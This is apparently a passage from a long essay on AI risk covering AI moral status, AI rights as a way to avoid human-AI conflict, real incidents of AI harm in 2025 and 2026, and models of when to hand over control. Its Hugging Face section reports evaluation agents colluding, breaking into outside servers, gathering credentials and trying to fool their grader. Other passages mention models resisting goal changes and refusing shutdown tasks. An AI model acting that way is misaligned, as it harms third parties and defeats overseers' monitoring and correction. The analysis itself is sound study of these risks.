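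Bradley and Saad then apply the argument to Antony, a descendant of today's language models who has features that some scientific theories associate with consciousness. One is a global workspace, a hub that broadcasts information to the other parts of a mind. Antony is less like a human than Emma is, so he is less likely to be a moral patient, but it is harder to tell what would hurt him. In a 2020 survey, about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it.

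The argument is strongest for Emma, whose brain is a copy of human ones, and weaker for systems whose reports of pain could be imitations of human writing. But how badly OpenMind wronged Emma is a poor guide to whether she will turn on her makers. If alignment succeeded, she would no longer object to what OpenMind did or resent anyone for it, however serious the wrong. If alignment failed, she might well resent her treatment, but her goals would also conflict with human ones, so she would be dangerous even if OpenMind had been kind.

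Bradley and Saad would prefer a worldwide moratorium on more advanced systems until people have a plan for both problems, but they admit this may be unrealistic. They also suggest banning certain designs, funding research on AI interests, giving some systems legal protection and taxing mistreatment. The tax rate could depend on how strongly a system shows signs of being a moral patient, multiplied by how bad its treatment would be if it were one. For a system with 20% of the signs and treatment half as bad as the worst, the tax would be 10% of the full rate.

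Of the measures developers have taken, Bradley and Saad single out Anthropic's hiring of an AI welfare officer, to their knowledge the first at a major developer. They welcome such posts but don't think one would be enough for Emma. An officer could argue for her inside the company but could do little for the copies of her it had sold to foreign armies.

### How much could be at stake

In an essay on the moral status of AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to convey the scale of the question by comparing AI computation with that of human brains. He uses an estimate that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, one brain would need more than 10,000 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train the model Grok 3. The Nvidia chips then in use could do about as much computing as four million brains, and their total capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year. Ten more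 years of such growth would take that capacity past that of all human brains combined, though Carlsmith warns that the growth may not last.

These figures count calculations, so they measure suffering only if calculation produces it. Carlsmith worries that people could care too little about AI systems or too much. They could create billions of minds and treat them as property. They could also sacrifice people for systems that feel nothing, like someone who saves two teddy bears from a fire and leaves a child behind. Relaxing safety measures for the sake of such systems could make an AI takeover more likely.

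Even if people recognised that AI systems can suffer, they might treat them much the same. Carlsmith recalls people telling him that eating meat was wrong but that they did it anyway, and slaveholders knew that slaves were conscious. In the passage that TIME quotes, Bolotnikova doubts that people would acknowledge sentience in AI at all.

Carlsmith thinks people are right to feel that AI is a measure of them, because it will show whether they honestly tried to find out if AI systems suffer. Unlike the judgement by a superintelligence that Van Belle describes, this measure doesn't require a judge. If the systems were suffering and nobody had tried to check, people would have acted badly even if no AI ever held it against them.

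### Rights as a way to prevent a war

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a case for AI rights that doesn't depend on whether AI can suffer. It considers AI systems that are at least somewhat misaligned, can think strategically and have moderate power. Under present law, the company that builds such a system owns it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want to switch the system off or reprogram it. The system will resist, since either would stop it from achieving its goals. The company, and perhaps the government, will respond with more force, and each side does best to disable the other first.

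Salib and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, call this a prisoner's dilemma. The invented numbers below illustrate their reasoning, and the humans' payoff is listed first. Attacking means trying to destroy the other side or permanently disempower it.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

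As in Gawdat's arms race, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment would hardly help, because it already expects humans to switch it off.

An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* compares a right for AI systems not to suffer needless harm to the rights that people have granted some animals. Salib and Goldstein think that neither this right nor a right against arbitrary shutdown would prevent a conflict, because humans could not credibly promise to respect such rights as AI grew more capable, and because the rights mostly take from one side what they give to the other. In the table, each side needs more than 5 from peace before it will give up attacking. Peace is worth 6 in total, so no way of dividing it gives both sides enough.

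Trade can increase the total payoff. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. An AI might sell humans a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to exterminate each other, since the wronged side wouldn't survive to sue, but they can enforce millions of small contracts. If future trade raises each side's payoff from peace from 3 to 7, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

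These rights would also answer part of Bradley and Saad's complaint, since Emma has no property and cannot make contracts. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people who care mainly about AI suffering should support them too, because the rights can be granted without first settling what consciousness is, and they let a system pursue whatever is good for it. But a right to sue over a broken contract would not stop a developer from deceiving or brainwashing a system before it was ready to sign one.

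### How far trade could keep the peace

Even with trade, each side would attack if it were sure that the other was about to, because it would get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. If each side thinks the other will keep the peace with probability q, keeping the peace is worth 7q and attacking is worth 1 + 4q, so peace is better only when q is above one third. If trade added 11 instead of 4, peace would be better whenever q was above one tenth. Rights could therefore make peace easier to sustain, but a government and an AI system could still start a war out of fear that neither wanted, as pairs of governments have done.

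Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep an advantage in some work for longer than many assume, and they point out that trade can benefit both sides even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of research or 20 of nursing in an hour, while a human can produce 1 of research or 2 of nursing. The AI gives up 5 units of research for each unit of nursing it produces, while the human gives up only half a unit. Both gain if the AI buys nursing from the human for more than half a unit of research but less than 5 units.

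But this doesn't guarantee the human a living. She can earn at most 10 units of research an hour, so if her food and housing cost 12, she will go hungry even though the trade benefits both sides. The horses that Soares mentions could still pull carts when they lost their jobs. Property rights could even make her position worse, since an AI that could legally buy farmland might outbid everyone who needed it for food, as Kulveit and his co-authors fear.

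Trade also gives the AI resources that could help it win a later conflict. A system that was certain to win, with almost no losses, would gain nearly everything that humans own by conquest. Peace would be better for it only if living humans kept producing something it could not make itself with fewer resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen, and they treat these rights as a foundation for legal duties that AI systems would also have to obey. The rights are most useful while each side is strong enough to hurt the other, so people would have to grant them during the period of human control.

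The companies that own the systems would also have to be made to agree. A company that could keep all the money from a system's work has little reason to let the system keep some of it. Governments might have to impose the change on companies that told them, perhaps sincerely, that their systems were perfectly aligned and needed no rights.

### Imitation, bargaining and moral verdicts

Imitation is the best-supported way in which human conduct could affect how AI treats people. Language models have picked up the customs of the people who wrote their training text, including the inconsistent custom of protecting dogs and eating pigs. But the customs they have picked up so far mostly favour humans, and the studies do not show a model treating humans as humans treat pigs.

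There is much less evidence for bargaining. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing systems resisted attempts to change their goals, which supports their account of why a conflict might start but not their claim that bargaining would help. The finding that models give more protection to systems that have cooperated with them is more relevant, because it suggests that a record of cooperation can affect how a model treats another agent. But a model that rewards a helpful colleague might still break an agreement when it would gain by doing so. A developer could test this by promising a system something it seemed to want, keeping the promise in some trials and breaking it in others, and then giving the system a chance to cheat.

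For a moral verdict to count against humans, a model would have to treat people worse because it condemned what they had done. Some models partly met this condition. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in particular sometimes refused a task because they considered it unethical to shut down another system. They objected to the instruction but did not go on to punish whoever had given it. The models that called a third of the speciesist statements wrong did not have to act on that opinion.

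The experiment with the human colleague could be adapted to test whether a model judges people by how they treat animals. The model would again have to grade an employee who will lose her job if the grade is low, and her work and record of cooperation would be the same in every trial. Her file would mention that she owns a large pig farm in half the trials and a vineyard in the other half. Lower grades for the pig farmer would be a first sign that the model holds the treatment of animals against her. Researchers would still have to find out whether it also holds that treatment against other people.

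## Who was in control when AI did harm in 2025 and 2026

Gawdat, like many of the people who want to restrain the powerful, thinks that people control AI today and that the harm comes from them. This assumption can already be tested against the harm AI has done, unlike the question of whether a superintelligence would condemn humanity for its pig farms. The assumption held in some cases in 2025 and 2026. In others, a system did things nobody had asked for, or people acted on false information from a machine they had trusted.

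### People who directed the system

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding assistant, Claude Code, for espionage. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People still chose the targets and made the main decisions in each attack, such as how much data to take. They also had to check the AI's results, because some of the passwords it reported didn't work.

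This was plainly misuse, because a system that followed its operators' wishes more closely would have made the spying more effective. Almost everything the public knows about the attacks comes from Anthropic, which could see them because they went through its service. If the spies had run a model on their own computers, no developer would have been able to see or report the attacks.

Armed forces also openly direct AI systems to do harm. The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Maven, made by Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources for commanders. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but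 *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Maven had reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in a Pentagon inquiry.

People made the decisions that mattered most. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. There is no sign that Maven did anything its users hadn't asked for.

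Both cases support the view that the people in control are the danger, though the war supports it less clearly than the spying. The United States bombed other countries long before it had Maven, and it is hard to tell how many of the strikes on Iran would have happened without it. AI clearly changed the pace. More than 1,000 targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. Officers had decided on many of them beforehand, but also in a hurry. Gawdat predicted that armies would stop asking people to approve each attack, but in Iran people still did so, with much less time to think about each one.

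### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data known as a flag. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities.

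Some exercises were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed among themselves, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI let outside researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examine what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

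The models write out their reasoning as they work, so the investigators could study why the agents joined. Many had given up on solving their exercises and were trying to trick the program that graded them. They already had a way to work out the flags, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained them, though OpenAI had never included such a check. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader.

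The damage was limited. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Over the following days, the agents also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

People chose the models, the exercises and the conditions, but the agents chose the victim. Many of them recognised that attacking it went beyond their task. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at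 least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

This is the best public evidence so far for part of MIRI's argument. The agents pursued a high score even when it no longer reflected what OpenAI wanted to measure. They also collected credentials and computer access because these might be useful later, as MIRI expects of a system with almost any goal. OpenAI compares their cheating to that of the boat-racing program, which Narayanan and Kapoor could dismiss as merely useless. But the agents at Hugging Face were very good at breaking into servers, even though they were wrong about what the grader checked.

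They did not try to seize lasting power, however. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents that planned to falsify the records of their work were trying to fool the automatic grader rather than people. They never found a general way to trick the grader during the period investigated. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot", and Chan and colleagues use it to illustrate their warning about systems that escape their test environments.

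Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff investigated and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, a security team took the affected service offline and blocked some of the routes the agents had used. But the managers handling the problem did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed on 7 July.

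Agents reached the internet again the next day. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, and worked out on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, that its agents were probably responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company already had software that checks its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym tests.

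Whether people were in control therefore depends on which of the three powers is meant. OpenAI directed the agents in the sense that it had set their task. It could also stop them, and did once it understood what was happening. But for eleven days it could not correct them, because nobody in a position to act knew that anything needed correcting. By the stricter standard from Tsinghua CISS, which requires a controller to be able to judge a system accurately and adjust it, OpenAI lost control for those eleven days and then regained it.

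The decision to let the test continue in June was a mistake, and someone who thinks people are the real danger could point to it. But it is a different kind of fault from a general's order to attack his opponents. Kinder managers at OpenAI would not have helped unless they also read the alerts. The case gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because ordinary monitoring would probably have caught the agents early. But the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain them.

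### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report said that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and it had misidentified the material. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said, "It almost started a war." Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives a full account of CNN's story.

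After the chatbot reached its false conclusion, the analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. This second use may have mattered as much as the first. An officer has some reason to doubt a chatbot's answer but will assume that a trained person checked a report in the usual format. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that, according to intelligence experts, the American government has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce.

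Nobody was hurt, and a person caught the mistake, which counts in favour of human control. But the check came very late, and no rule required that person to look again. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American missiles struck a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry have described its findings to reporters anonymously. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and satellite pictures from 2018 showed a football pitch and painted walls. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system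 that was not connected to the targeting database.

Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

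Palantir has a point, since the false record came from people. Maven seems to have contributed to the disaster because people trusted it to do a check it was not doing. Suppose three officers review each target, and each has an 80% chance of spotting an outdated record. If they work independently, all three will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the outdated records, or 8 in 1,000. If all three skip the check because they assume the software has done it, and it hasn't, every outdated record gets through, even though three people reviewed each target.

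Special teams used to provide another check by looking for risks to civilians before a strike. Their reviews had become routine but were never compulsory. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. None of the teams reviewed the school, and the officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the military project that Maven grew out of, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. United Nations investigators concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

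In *The Real Danger Of AI*, Johnstone (2026) cites the ship and the school as evidence that AI is "fully controlled by humans who are stupid and evil". She also writes that a Pentagon report has officially concluded that over-reliance on Maven contributed to the bombing. The Pentagon has published no such report. In October, its leaders planned to hold its report on the school strike until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

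Johnstone is right that neither case involved a machine escaping control. People could have refused to board the ship or bomb the school, and people alone decided to hurry the planning and cut the civilian protection teams. But as far as anyone has shown, the people who approved the strike did not know the building was a school, and the analyst did not mean to deceive anyone about the ship. Both cases are closer to passive loss of control, in which people keep the authority to decide but stop checking what they are deciding. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the same habit spreading through a whole society.

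The strike on the school also counts against Gawdat's hope that an AI system would refuse to carry out a massacre. A system that relied on the same database would have taken the school for a Revolutionary Guard facility and had no reason to object. It might have attacked sooner, without the officers who had at least some chance of noticing the football pitch. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. The function may well save lives, but it also gives officers a better reason to leave the checking to Maven.

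### How far these cases can be trusted

The public learns about different kinds of harm in different ways, so the group with the most cases is not necessarily the greatest danger.

| Case | Who revealed AI's part in it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Anthropic | Little beyond Anthropic's own account |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack | About 1,300 records of agents' work, which OpenAI gave to the investigators |
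| Chinese ship | Four anonymous sources, through CNN | No published document |
| School in Minab | Unnamed officials, through reporters | Satellite pictures and the United Nations' findings |

Cases in which people direct AI to do harm may be less likely to become public than cases in which a system goes beyond its instructions. A government that uses AI to watch its opponents has a strong reason to keep it secret, whereas a developer keeps detailed records of its own tests and may have to explain a break-in to the victim. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the public hears about 5% of the first kind of case and 50% of the second. Three known cases of each would then mean 60 real cases of the first kind and 6 of the second. But the second kind could instead be the more underreported, because developers can keep embarrassing tests to themselves and a system that hid its actions well enough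 would never appear in anyone's records.

The Hugging Face investigation was unusually open, but OpenAI set its limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about the report, though they stand by its findings. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

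The attack is also harder to interpret because it began in a test. Ordinary users don't switch off a chatbot's safeguards and give it 198 exercises that no model has solved. But people do give agents impossible tasks by accident, and spies and soldiers may want systems with fewer safeguards than the public gets. The test conditions make the attack a poor guide to how often similar attacks would happen elsewhere, but the agents did break into a real company, Hugging Face.

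The worst of these cases killed more than 150 people, and none came close to a catastrophe in Grey and Segerie's sense. All of them happened while people could still stop the systems involved. They show that the period of human control is dangerous, sometimes because of what people want and sometimes because people aren't paying attention. Since no case comes from after a handover, we can't tell from them whether that period would be safer or more dangerous.

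The Hugging Face records might have offered a hint, since they contain the reasoning of agents that had escaped their developer's monitoring. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident should ask whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances. The investigation OpenAI agreed to did not cover that question.

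## Whether stronger and longer human control lowers the total risk

Making AI more obedient would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would also have made Claude Code more useful to the spies who used it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that people will face the same trade-off with far more powerful systems, whose disobedience or misuse could be catastrophic.

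### An obedient system and its owner

One argument assumes that people have a realistic chance of soon building AI that outperforms humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work, and that this AI would pursue goals and could dominate humanity if it tried. Developers then face a dilemma. If they fail to align the system, it may take power, as MIRI expects. If they succeed, whoever commands it can dominate everyone else, and plausibly nobody is fit to hold that much power.

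Both horns of the dilemma assume that AI could become powerful enough to defeat humanity. Anyone who thinks a disloyal system could do this should expect a loyal one to be able to do it for a dictator. Narayanan and Kapoor can escape the dilemma because they think people can keep AI from gaining that much power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also look for ways to reduce the danger of an AI takeover without making AI any more useful to a dictator. One would be to give AI limited goals, if developers could do so reliably, because a misaligned system might then not seek unlimited power. A system whose goal is to have fun tonight would soon have all the power it needs, whereas one that aims to maximise pleasure everywhere and for ever could always use more.

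Aligning an AI system always means aligning it with some group, and the people in danger are those outside that group. In principle, developers could avoid this danger by aligning the system with every moral patient. But the methods that align a system with all of humanity can also realign it with one person. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, for example, and a small amount of further training can undo this. A general who stole a ministry's cyber-defence system, or threatened its engineers, could use the same methods to make it serve him.

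The effect of human control on the total risk depends largely on whether a system's goals change with those of whoever controls it. Suppose a system learned its goals from a minister who respected the law, and a general then replaced her. With static alignment, the system keeps its original goals, so it may obstruct the general. But it may also obstruct a lawful successor who wants something new, and end up misaligned with everybody. With dynamic alignment, its goals follow those of whoever is in charge, so it will serve a reformer and a tyrant equally well.

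The table summarises how Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect various measures to affect each danger. A model's weights are the numbers that training sets.

| Measure | Danger of AI takeover | Danger of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI to follow instructions closely | Lower | Higher |
| Making AI easy to correct | Lower | Higher |
| Giving AI less independence | Lower | Higher |
| Keeping its behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it | Higher if its goals were bad to begin with | Lower |
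| Slowing the race, independent risk assessments, liability for harm | Lower | Lower |
| Publishing a model's weights | Unclear, since more people can study it but nobody can keep it aligned | Unclear, since more people can misuse it but fewer can monopolise it |

"Misalignment or Misuse? The AGI Alignment Tradeoff" concludes that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. It doesn't recommend giving up on alignment, which may still be worth the added risk. It calls for more research on robustness and on containing systems that may be misaligned, and it considers good governance essential.

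They can't say how much more likely alignment makes misuse. Much of their evidence comes from users who trick chatbots into giving forbidden answers, which shows that misuse is hard to prevent but not that alignment made it more likely. Their argument for that is that nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that ignores instructions. This is convincing for a dictator who has to hold a country for decades, but a single attack may need much less obedience. The spies who used Claude Code succeeded in a few cases even though it gave them passwords that didn't work.

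### Control against distribution

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, made a broader version of this argument in July 2026. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published on the blog Windows on Theory, he imagines that advanced AI has turned out very badly and considers what might have gone wrong. He warns that a measure against one disaster can make another more likely. Restricting the best systems to governments and trusted companies keeps them from terrorists but makes the few who can use them very powerful. Giving everyone access spreads power more evenly, but also spreads the ability to do harm.

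Barak thinks neither extreme would work, and he would decide case by case. He wants to spread AI widely in computer security. Cheap coding lets companies fix flaws without giving up new features, and AI agents could install updates for hospitals that can't afford security staff. He is less sure that defenders have the advantage against biological weapons. He wants AI systems to refuse dangerous questions about them, mainly to allow time for early detection of viruses, faster vaccines and better protective equipment.

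Barak disagrees with Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar about how much people can rely on systems that refuse to help with a coup. A system on a classified network has too little information about the outside world to tell whether an order is part of a seizure of power. He also doesn't want AI to decide for itself when to leak state secrets. He would rather give courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI of their own to watch the government. Officials could let an AI inspector read far more secret files than a human one, because they could erase its memory afterwards.

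This combines control with distribution, since the general's system still obeys him but he is no longer the only person who has one. It works only if he has to let the inspectors in. A legislature would need to secure the right to inspect while he still depended on it for money and soldiers.

### How long to wait

Even if people agreed on how strong control should be, they would still have to decide how long to keep it. An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows what the answer depends on. Let h be the chance each year that humans cause an irreversible catastrophe. Let m be the chance of catastrophe if the handover happened today, and k the rate at which preparation reduces it. After T years of preparation, the danger at handover is m·e^(−kT). The chance of coming through both the wait and the handover is then:

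(1 − h)^T × (1 − m·e^(−kT))

If m = 0.3 and k = 0.2, the danger at handover falls from 30% today to 11% after five years and 4% after ten.

| Years of preparation | Chance of coming through if h = 1% | Chance of coming through if h = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% |
| 10 | 87% | 71% |
| 15 | 85% | 62% |

Each year of waiting carries the same danger from people, but the benefit of waiting shrinks because less danger remains at handover. The best time to hand over is after about nine years if h is 1% and after about four years if h is 3%. If h is above about 8%, an immediate handover is best. Lowering h does more good than choosing the perfect date. The best date gives a 77% chance if h is 3% and an 87% chance if h is 1%.

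### The positions as numbers

Gawdat's position amounts to a high h and a low m, because he distrusts the people in charge and trusts superior intelligence. If both are 5% and k is still 0.2, an immediate handover gives a 95% chance of a safe outcome. Waiting 12 years, his shorter estimate of how long the dystopia will last, reduces that chance to 54%.

MIRI's position corresponds to a very high m and a low k. Suppose m is 95% and k is 0.02, so that preparation takes generations. If h is 1%, the best wait is about 52 years, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 39%. If h is 0.1%, the best wait is about 150 years and the chance is 82%. A halt that lasts for generations therefore requires a much safer world. The halt itself might help make the world safer by keeping more dangerous systems out of people's hands.

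MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Davidson, worry that h is high but think that laws and safeguards can lower it. They would try to lower h before arguing about T.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a handover, so for them only (1 − h)^T matters. If the yearly risk h stayed at 1%, the chance of surviving a century would be 37%, so they need h to keep falling. If h started at 1% and fell by a tenth of its value every year, the chance of survival would never drop below about 90%. This is a good reason for their emphasis on making society hard to attack.

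### What the calculation leaves out

In reality h may change. If AI keeps improving while people control it, they will have increasingly dangerous tools. If h started at 1% and rose by one percentage point a year, ten years of preparation would give a 54% chance of coming through, rather than the 87% if h stayed at 1%. A pause in AI development might keep h down, so a long period of human control with a pause is very different from one without.

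But a pause could also reduce k. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the dangers of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models. If so, k was close to zero in 2023 and is higher now.

The value of k could even be negative. Barak finds it hard to believe that misalignment would stay exactly constant as AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He expects it to grow or shrink, and he is optimistic that developers can make it shrink. If it grew, with k at −0.05 and h at 1%, five years of waiting would reduce the chance of coming through safely from 70% to 58%.

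The trade-off between misalignment and misuse makes it harder to choose h and k separately. Suppose better alignment techniques raised k from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised h from 1% to 2%, because plotters could use the same techniques. The best possible chance would fall from 87% to 84%, even though preparation would be faster.

People may also lose control by accident before the planned handover. Suppose the chance of this is 2% each year, and 80% of such accidents are catastrophic. With h at 1%, this added risk lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 85% to 78% for a five-year wait and from 87% to 74% for a ten-year wait, so the five-year wait becomes the better choice. Extending the planned period gives an accidental loss of control more time to happen, so someone who fears one has to work on preventing it instead.

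The formula also assumes that the danger at handover depends only on time. If the safety tax peaks at moderate superintelligence, a year spent at that level is more dangerous than a year before reaching it. Delay also does harm by postponing cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

### How long the period may last

Forecasters mostly predict what AI will be able to do, and we can't infer from those predictions when people will lose the power to overrule it. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those at Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right, the period of human control will begin in 2027 or has already begun.

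Chan and colleagues say people should take seriously the possibility that AI research becomes fully automated within the next few years. If humans lost control as a result, the whole period of human control might last only a few years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher would match the best humans at AI research and fully automate it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate nearly all white-collar work. Neither milestone marks the end of human control, since a company could have a superhuman researcher and still be able to switch it off, or could lose control of a weaker AI. But the milestones make it possible to estimate how much time a particular measure would add.

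Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's estimates for the effect of a "waiting period", during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. The median estimates are that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the superhuman researcher by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The ranges around these medians are very wide.

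In the calculation above, with h at 1%, extending a three-year period by four months raises the chance of getting through safely from 81.1% to 81.8%. The gain is small, but it would be larger if k were higher than 0.2 or if researchers used the extra months especially well.

### Pacing the frontier

Employees of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) thought that by August 2026 the AI race already looked like a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. The companies had no formal agreement. The White House was planning to vet leading models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry standards body to test them.

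Amodei took up the idea of pacing in September. He named two reasons, the growing use of AI to build AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

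Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers use the time to improve alignment.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. It would also impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days and regulate the pace of progress. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements than cap companies' computing power, but he proposes no specific thresholds.

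Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. Smaller research projects continue. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period as well. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a rapid acceleration would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

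UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an adjustable limit on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that it had reliable protection against that level's dangers, beginning with people's ability to see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring how smart a model is partly by how well it predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this differently, so their results are hard to compare. UA.News adds that OpenAI has not explained what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

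### Objections from both sides

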